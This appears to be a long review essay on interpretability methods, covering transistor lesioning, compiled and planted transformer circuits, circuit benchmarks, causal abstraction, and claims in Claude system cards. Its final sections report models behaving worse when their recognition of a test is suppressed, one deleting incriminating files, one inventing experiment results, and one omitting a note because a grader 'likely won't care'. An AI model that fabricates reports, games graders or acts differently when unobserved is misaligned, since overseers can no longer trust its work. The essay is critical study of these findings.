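The readers' reply seems the better one for specific tasks. A brain may never have to move its program to another machine, but it has to keep working while its proteins wear out and its blood sugar rises and falls. Evolution therefore had a reason to protect signalling from many such changes, and the steady ATP levels in active neurons are one example. But to settle the matter either way, researchers have to measure how much each possible influence improves the prediction, not just list the influences. Chen and colleagues' experiments begin to do this for astrocyte calcium.

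### Thagard's argument from energy

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, takes a more direct route from housekeeping to what minds can be made of. Substrate independence is the view that thinking and computing do not depend on any particular kind of physical implementation. Thagard's argument against it has four steps:

1. Any real system depends on energy to process information.
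2. The energy it can use depends on the material it is made of.
3. So its information processing depends on that material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. An animal depends on food and its food depends on rain, but an animal in a zoo can live through a drought. Thagard therefore claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

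The last step is weaker than the third. Step 3 shows at most that information processing needs some material and some source of energy. Defenders of substrate independence can accept this, because they deny only that it needs a *particular* kind. A laptop needs a power source, but it gives the same sum on battery power as on mains power. In the terms of causal specificity, energy is an enabling condition here, and the need for an enabling condition does not determine what has to supply it.

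Thagard's practical evidence is stronger. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart estimated in 2020 that an artificial network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on the computers of that time, about 25 million times as much. Chips that imitate neurons need considerably less power. Speed matters too, because an animal has to recognise a predator in time to escape. Energy can therefore rule out many materials for a brain that has to work in real time inside a body. This is close to Cao's conclusion that function limits what can perform it, but it does not show that two systems within those limits must compute different things.

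## Do the methods find the right answer when the design is known?

Neuroscience's standard methods detected a lot of structure in a chip that engineers fully understand, but they did not reveal how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording applied the methods to a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the chip, the 6502, as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as the equivalent of an animal behaviour. They knew the state of all 3,510 transistors at every step, which is better data than any neuroscientist has from a brain.

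### A processor as a laboratory animal

To remove a transistor, they forced it to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the game's first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

The transistors carry out simple general operations, such as adding two binary digits, and none specialises in a game. But because one game's start-up depended on an operation that the other two could do without, an investigator might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors.

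Support is easiest to confuse with computation among the 1,560 transistors that stopped every game when disabled. Disabling a transistor that passes on the clock's pulses would stop all three games, and so would disabling one that does arithmetic for all three. The 1,565 transistors that made no difference when disabled are not necessarily idle. The test started the games but nobody played them, so it may have used only part of what the chip can do.

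Jonas and Kording also recorded from the chip's transistors, counting each switch from off to on as a spike. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the most recent pixel, but none of the five they illustrate directly controls brightness. The tuning more likely arises because the stages of a game differ both in how bright the screen is and in which operations the chip performs.

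The six signals that summarize the chip's activity picked up both the clock and the read-write signal, which switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. These matches are real, but the analysis doesn't show that the clock and the read-write signal do different kinds of work. The clock is support, but the read-write signal is part of the computation, because it depends on the instruction and a chip that wrote when it should have read would produce wrong answers.

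Three other methods gave results that would look respectable in a paper about a brain.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "cell types" | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products |
| Predicting one region from another's past activity (Granger causality) | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator, which collects results, on the other registers | The accumulator does influence them |

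Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, work in parallel and can take over for one another. Jonas and Kording also address the objection that brain areas are more specialised than transistors, which would make recording from a single area more informative. They reply that this specialisation may be partly an illusion, because careful studies have found very varied responses within one area.

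A better objection is that no careful experimenter would compare whole video games. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say they tested a naive use of the methods, and that removing transistors would be more informative if they could control which code the chip was running. Patching single transistors between a run on 2 + 3 and a run on 2 + 4 would then separate the clock from the adder. So the study is strong evidence against comparing complicated behaviours, but much weaker evidence against experiments that change one thing at a time.

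### Transformers compiled from programs

Jonas and Kording recommend testing a method on systems whose workings are known before trusting it on brains. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have built such systems. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer.

One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. The compiler turns the marking into an MLP and the averaging into an attention head, and gives each variable its own direction in the residual stream.

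The compiled network also contains housekeeping that its designers put there. One coordinate of the residual stream is always 1, and the MLPs use it as a constant. Every text begins with a start token, which the heads need to produce arbitrary attention patterns. This token's role resembles that of an attention sink. Two of the four layers do nothing and are there only because the standard design alternates attention with MLPs, starting with attention.

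We therefore know what results a method that distinguishes computation from housekeeping should give on these networks. For example, patching the constant coordinate changes nothing, but setting it to 0 removes a constant that the MLPs rely on. Lindner and colleagues left out layer normalisation, however, so their networks can't be used to test whether a method recognises housekeeping that depends on normalisation, such as that done by entropy neurons.

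Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share a direction. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions by training one extra matrix. This removed unneeded features and made the less important ones overlap, as seems to happen in trained networks. But the parts that were zero before compression stayed zero.

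### Trained networks with planted circuits

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains more realistic test cases, made by training 86 ordinary small transformers to each follow a known design. The design is a Tracr program for 85 of them and a simplified version of GPT-2's name-completion circuit for the other.

They assign each step $V$ of the program to a part $\Pi(V)$ of the network. During training they run both on a base input $b$, replace the step and its part with their values on a source input $s$, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. Writing $H$ for the program and $N$ for the network, the penalty is

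$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow \Pi(V)(s)}(b)\big).$$

This uses activation patching as a training signal, but it does not constrain the parts that have no assigned step. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$ and the assigned part does so perfectly, while one unassigned part adds $x$ to the output and another subtracts it. The network passes every test above because the extra terms cancel. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty whenever patching an unassigned part changes the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of test succeeded on every validation example.

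The second penalty does not remove support. Gupta and colleagues point out that an unassigned part can still add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant for itself has no effect. The "true circuit" in these networks is therefore the part that computes, and a method scores worse if it also picks out a constant the network needs.

On the 16 networks, ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns which whole components to keep. ACDC patches connections one by one and drops those that hardly affect the output. Testing each connection this way is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect of a patch from a gradient instead. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) does this by multiplying the difference between a signal's two values by the slope of the output at one of them, but it performed poorly. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope along the path between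 the two inputs, was competitive with ACDC.

A small example shows why the averaging helps. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat, and the signal is 3 on one input and 0 on the other. Patching changes the output by 1. The slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of $3 \times 0 = 0$. Along the path from 0 to 3, the slope is 1 for the first third and zero for the rest, so the average slope is 1/3 and the estimate is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, which matches patching.

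The planted networks resemble ordinary networks more than compiled ones do. Their weights are distributed more like those of ordinary networks, and their accuracy falls in a more similar way when researchers remove the parts that ACDC rejected. But they are tiny and each performs a single task, so they have too few features to overlap in the way that makes large models hard to interpret.

### Scoring circuits in ordinary models

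The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of 2025 compares methods on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. Its tasks include name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits, so MIB asks how well a proposed circuit $C$ does the task while everything outside it takes its values from a different prompt. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

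$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. MIB measures this for circuits containing different proportions $k$ of the model and combines the results into two scores:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

Circuits that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. But the benchmark always counts a higher CPR as better, even above 1.

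*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Below are some of the results for name completion in GPT-2 Small, where choosing connections at random gives a CMD of 0.75.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 0.03 |
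| Dropping connections with inconsistent effects | 1.89 | 0.02 |

The two scores in the third row cannot come from the same set of circuits. If faithfulness averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43, but the reported distance is 0.03. The method must have produced different circuits for the two columns, so the circuit a researcher reports depends on which score they want to improve.

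A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 if it leaves out parts that oppose the right answer. In the earlier example, the core neuron adds 4 to the right answer's score and the counterweight subtracts 1, so a circuit with only the core has a faithfulness of 4/3. Leaving out the counterweight raises the CPR, even though the counterweight is part of how the model arrives at its answer.

This matters for the current leader, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which trains a score for every part of the model. Each training step picks a random number $k$ and adjusts the scores so that the model still does the task when only the top $k$ parts keep their own values. The method averaged 5.6 on MIB's secret test, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Since a perfect copy of the model would get 1, the lead must come largely from circuits that favour the right answer more strongly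 than the model does.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. It has no upper limit and gives most weight to very large circuits. Even a random ordering of the parts scores about 0.25, because faithfulness must reach 1 once the circuit contains the whole model. They propose a score that counts how often the circuit favours the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. Their method also does well on this score.

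Other methods do better on CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, a modified gradient method, had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that JuntaLearner, which scores sets of parts together, beat the published Matryoshka circuits on CMD. In the same paper, patching GPT-2 Small's name movers as a group lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while patching their backups lowered it by 0.74. When later parts were held at their normal values so that they could not compensate, patching the name movers lowered it by 1.16 and patching the backups by 0.60.

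They also introduce a score called *net*, which comes close to measuring causal specificity. It is the damage that patching a circuit does to the circuit's own task, minus the average damage to other tasks. A part scores low if many tasks depend on it. Using this score would keep general support out of a circuit, but it would also penalise a shared adder, even though the adder computes in every task that uses it.

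MIB includes some InterpBench networks, whose true circuits are known. The best result on these was 0.81, for a version of EAP-IG, compared with 0.44 for random choice. Another version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP's 0.73, so EAP-IG's advantage in Gupta and colleagues' tests does not hold for every version and setting. The competition's new entries have no scores on these networks, so it is unclear whether they are better at finding true circuits or only at raising faithfulness.

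### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts (or the correct answer, in a task comparing years) when everything outside the circuit took values from other prompts.

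Researchers ran four automated methods on four tasks in pretrained models and compared the circuits each method found. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with higher faithfulness agreed with the model less often. The difference in agreement was usually small, about one or two percentage points. Some disagreement between the two measures is inevitable, because a tiny change in probability can flip an answer and a large one can leave it the same.

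The mistakes were much worse when Geng and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero to calculate faithfulness. In one InterpBench network, they compared the planted circuit with altered versions of it. The worse circuit scored as more faithful in 72% of the comparisons, even though it matched the model's answers less often, by an average of 61 percentage points. This is probably because the planted circuit needs constants that unassigned parts of the network can supply, and setting those parts to zero removes the constants. An altered circuit that includes some of those parts can then score higher, even though it has lost part of the computation.

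Geng and colleagues tested whether such replacements cause the wrong rankings. They took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their normal values, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to find that selection and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about a twentieth of the groups of connections, typically those leading into one component, was enough.

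With 50 attempts, some selections might reverse a close ranking without restoring anything the circuit specially depends on. The result is therefore better evidence that the ranking depends on what surrounds the circuit than that the circuit needs any particular signal. Geng and colleagues say that the restored signals may carry task information or may only stabilise the conditions in which the circuit works. They also judge which circuit is better by replacing everything outside each one, so their standard cannot identify the true mechanism either. By this standard, the circuit that researchers worked out by hand for completing Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, and several automated methods found circuits that did slightly better.

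### Matching a network to an algorithm

A circuit identifies the parts that matter but not the algorithm they carry out. Researchers can test a proposed algorithm with *causal abstraction*. They map each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's state, then make the same change in both. If the outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a correct high-level description of the network.

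Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs $a \times b + c$. A researcher proposes that it follows an algorithm that first computes the product $P = a \times b$ and then adds $c$. On the input (1, 2, 3) the answer is 5, and on (4, 5, 6) the product is 20. Copying that product into the algorithm's run on (1, 2, 3) gives 20 + 3 = 23. If the researcher has correctly located $P$ in the network, copying the activity there from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should also give 23. The share of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

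The algorithm doesn't have to include constants or power supplies, because they stay at their normal level in every run. Causal abstraction can therefore describe a computation without describing its support, but it does not identify the support.

MIB's second set of tests looks for single variables in this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, distributed alignment search found the answer to a multiple-choice question with 100% accuracy at the best layer. For the "carry the one" step in adding two-digit numbers, the best layer reached only 65%. Either the method misses the carry variable, or the model adds without using one.

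### More than one explanation passes

More than one algorithm may pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small networks exhaustively for explanations that meet the criteria used in interpretability research. It found several circuits that could reproduce the same behaviour, and more than one interpretation for a single circuit. It also found that several algorithms matched the same network, and that an algorithm could match different parts of a network's activity.

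Some of this variety is harmless. If either of two parts can produce the output, a circuit with only one of them will pass, whichever one it is, because each is sufficient. Two algorithms can also describe the same process at different levels of detail. For example, a network might answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, using one unit that detects "at least one" and another that detects "both". One researcher might describe the two units separately, and another might say that together they count the active inputs. Both descriptions predict the result of every swap they cover.

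The harder problem is that the map can do the computing. Suppose a layer of the multiplying network holds only the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the network multiplies $a$ by $b$ later. A researcher can still describe the layer's state as $(P, b, c)$, where $P = a \times b$. To change $P$ to 20 while keeping $b = 2$ and $c = 3$, the researcher sets $a$ to 10, and the network then computes $10 \times 2 + 3 = 23$. The test succeeds, although no part of that layer holds the product.

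Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map can be any function, then under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network matches any algorithm, so passing the test reveals nothing about the network. Intuitively, a powerful enough map can recover the original input from the network's state, calculate whatever variable the algorithm calls for, and produce a new state that leads to the predicted output.

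The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that models store features as directions. This rules out the trick above, because no weighted sum of $a$, $b$ and $c$ equals $a \times b$. It also suits transformers, for the same reason that linear probes do. But it does not help if the network computes $a + b + c$ instead, because a linear map can find the sum $a + b$ in a layer that holds only the raw numbers. Sutter and colleagues argue that without the linear restriction, researchers have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against how good a match it gives.

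*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists have the same disagreement about maps between brains and computer models. Some find linear maps too permissive, and others needlessly restrictive. In small recurrent networks, researchers have found variables that no linear map captures, but nobody had shown a clear case in a pretrained large language model. This supports the linear restriction only weakly, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

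In the MIB competition, one team raised the average accuracy for finding a city's country in Llama-3.1-8B from 58% to 70% by adding non-linear steps to distributed alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls. One control would be to run the same search on a network with random weights, where success would mean that the non-linear steps are supplying the computation.

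## How well supported are laboratories' claims about what a model is doing?

The support ranges from good to thin. Anthropic's account of how a model adds two numbers is based on interventions that changed the answer in specific ways. Its claims about whether a model recognises a test, or knows that it has made something up, are harder to check, and some are based on reading the model's internal activity without changing it.

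### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two. For 36 + 59, the first path gives a sum near 92 and the second gives a sum ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

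When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They suggest that models learn to explain sums by imitating explanations in their training text, which is a different process from learning to add.

The internal evidence comes from an attribution graph. Researchers usually label the features in such a graph from a sample of texts, but here they could test the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One group of features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These are called *lookup-table features* because they act like entries in a memorised addition table.

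Ameisen and colleagues explain why a model needs something like them. A feature adds a contribution $u(a)$ from the first number to a contribution $v(b)$ from the second, and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. For any such feature,

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)].$$

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and is active when the total passes a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two both pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it as well, even though neither of those pairs sums to 5. So no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs an intermediate step.

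The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of selected groups of features. Reversing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

A clearer result came from a reference to an article in the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year of publication by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 features with 9 + 9 features, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9 = 18. Neither an enabling condition nor an unused copy could change the digit predictably in this way, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the right digit.

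The checks on the rest of the graph are looser. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, but they typically chose the layer at which an intervention had the largest effect, and they kept attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues point out that fixing attention makes the direct effect of one feature on the next almost certain to match the graph, so only the later effects and the final answer are real tests. Across 20 prompts, the influence that the graphs predicted between features correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing them. The predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

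The interventions are also weaker evidence against carrying than they look. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 require a carry, so a model that used the school method would also have changed its answer to 98 or 1998. The features for "near 92" stayed mostly intact when the researchers disrupted the last-digit path, which is better evidence because a carry has to pass from the ones to the tens. Swapping in features for 1 + 2 would be a stronger test. The school method would then give 83, since there is nothing to carry, while the parallel paths would give 93.

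Another route could still contribute, because the features reproduced the outputs of Haiku's MLPs with an error of about 22%, and the graph does not show what determines where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues also leave out of their simplified diagrams some necessary parts that they call "boring", such as features that mark the prompt as a maths problem. Those features are an enabling condition for adding two particular numbers.

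Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Many failures involve attention. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question with "B", for instance, the graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but not to whatever identified that option as correct. So the addition study is good evidence about addition, but it doesn't show that the method would work equally well on a question chosen because someone needs the answer.

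### Does Claude behave better because it recognises a test?

Laboratories publish a *system card* with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* claims that the model avoids misconduct partly because it internally recognises that it is being evaluated.

Researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one. In the final version, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were more active on tests of misconduct, but their activity on ordinary documents had hardly changed. For one set of tests, the researchers measured the features' activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have activated them.

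They then *steered* the model, which means adding a multiple of some direction $v$ to its internal state $h$ at every token:

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

A negative $\lambda$ weakens whatever the direction represents. The researchers tried 14 directions, ten of which were features from a sparse autoencoder. The other four came from contrast pairs. One, for example, was the model's state after "The following is a fictional scenario" minus its state after "The following is a real scenario".

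| Test | How often the unaltered model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios with a temptation (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the first test, all 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but most produced misaligned actions in 5% of cases or fewer. In one response, the steered model deleted incriminating files that it had refused to delete before. Even with the direction that had the largest effect, the model misbehaved slightly less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so on about 11% of these prompts.

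Anthropic tested whether strong steering in any direction makes a model misbehave by steering along ten random features at the same strength, and found no misaligned actions. If a random feature caused misconduct 3% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 prompts. General damage from steering could therefore still account for one or two cases in 100, but eight or nine are hard to explain that way.

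The comparison has gaps, though. Anthropic matched the random features in strength to the ten chosen features but did not standardise the strength of the four contrast-pair directions, and steering along one of those four led to the deleted files. Most random features also probably represent things unrelated to the scenario. A harder test would steer along features that are just as active on the same prompts but unrelated to testing. Anthropic's list of the features that rose most on these prompts includes some for document formatting, which would suit this test.

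*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), another steering study, shows why the choice of control matters. When the events in a model's stories were steered, a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 7 to 8 percentage points at two strengths. The chosen directions shifted it by 18 to 34 points more than the random one did, so the effect was real, but a researcher with no control would have misjudged its size.

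*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three kinds of control: random directions of equal length, directions derived from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disturb the model equally on unrelated prompts. The third is the strictest, because two directions of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. Steering changed behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. This rules out general damage as the explanation, but it does not show that the direction is the only mechanism behind the behaviour. A control can also be too similar to the direction being tested. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines how much of the target direction survives in comparison vectors built from the same examples with randomised signs.

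A direction can be mislabeled even if steering along it has a specific effect. Anthropic could not rule out that its directions mix recognition of a test with ethical conduct, although neither the contrast sentences nor the texts that activate the features mention ethics. Anthropic also suggests that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning somewhat, since the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

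Results from other models add to this doubt. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features for sycophancy raised its awareness of being evaluated about as much as steering with features for scheming. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a result similar to Sonnet 4.5's for the later Claude Mythos Preview, which cooperated more with misuse when its recognition of tests was suppressed. But *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in that system card, reports that steering towards positive emotions also increased destructive actions. Several quite different internal states can evidently affect misconduct.

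The Sonnet 4.5 features are more active on tests, so they are not steady background support, and the intervention makes it unlikely that they are all unused copies. It is less clear how much they normally contribute. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, their activity only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. The researchers also weakened only one direction at a time, which could hide part of the effect if the model has several redundant ways of recognising a test.

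The experiment does not show how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* treats 8% as a "more realistic" rate of misalignment than 0%, but that figure is roughly the highest result among 14 directions on one set of invented scenarios, and the same method gave 0% for financial crime. A steered model may also be in a state that ordinary use never produces. The result also does not imply that Claude was deceiving anyone, because, as Anthropic notes, recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

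Researchers can test what steering reveals by using models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project in which researchers trained models to act differently when evaluated. If steering weakens such a model's recognition of a test and brings out the behaviour it was trained to show outside tests, researchers have better grounds for trusting the method on a model like Claude.

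### Does Claude know when it has invented a result?

By 2026, Anthropic was making broader claims about what its models know. In June it said that Claude Mythos 5 was "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it did something reckless or destructive for a user. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic claimed more specifically that an early version of the model knew it was presenting false results.

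The model was rewriting the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It then wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had no way of running code in that session, so the result was certainly invented, but the claim that the model knew this as it wrote still needs evidence.

That evidence comes from a *natural language autoencoder*. One network turns an internal state into a short verbal description, and a second network estimates the original state from that description. Training the two together rewards descriptions that preserve information about the state. At the tokens where the model reported its test, the descriptions included the phrases "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

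Anthropic doesn't report any intervention on this activity or any comparison with sessions in which the model had run its tests, so we can't tell how often similar descriptions appear beside honest reports. If they appear whenever the model writes up a test, they don't help us tell whether the test took place.

Even if these descriptions appear only beside invented results, the state could contain the information without the model using it, just as neuron K copied the light but affected nothing. A model that can look back over a conversation will often carry traces of it, including the absence of any tool for running code. The network that writes the descriptions might also infer the conclusion by combining "there are no tools" with "the text reports a test", which is the same problem as with an overly flexible probe. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the technique used for Claude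 Mythos Preview could produce fabricated details, although Anthropic treated repeated mentions of a concept at different positions as solid evidence. Repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring positions draw on the same conversation.

Anthropic found the example by having a Claude-based investigator search transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, with instructions to look for mismatches between the model's internal activity and its words. Even a low error rate can make many of the findings from such a search wrong. For example, if 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a knowing fabrication, and the investigator finds all 10 but misjudges 1% of the rest, about half of the 20 or so cases it reports are wrong. People at Anthropic reviewed the findings, but a reviewer who reads the same mistaken description may well accept it.

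In a case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the descriptions of the model's internal state fit its behaviour more closely. An early version of the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count one receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the descriptions of its internal state included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and left out the note. An expectation that the grader wouldn't care would explain the omission, but so would an ordinary lapse, and Anthropic again reports no experiment that distinguishes these explanations.

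The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Claude Opus 5 before its release, was more cautious about the related question of whether models can act on an awareness of being tested that they never put into words. In findings that Anthropic reproduced in full, the institute said this was unclear, though it noted some evidence that they can. Anthropic did not consider any of its own September examples a sign of serious misalignment.

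Activation patching could test the claim about invented results. Researchers could create two sessions that match as closely as possible, except that the model runs the game in only one of them, and have it write the same sentence about its runs in both. They would copy the activity at that sentence from the session with the real run into the other, then ask the model whether it had run the game. If its answer changed from no to yes, and copying activity from unrelated passages had no such effect, then the model uses that activity to keep track of what it has done. If the answer stayed the same, the activity might hold information that the model doesn't use, or the model might have relied on the earlier conversation, which contains no run. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would also have to block the model's access to the earlier conversation.
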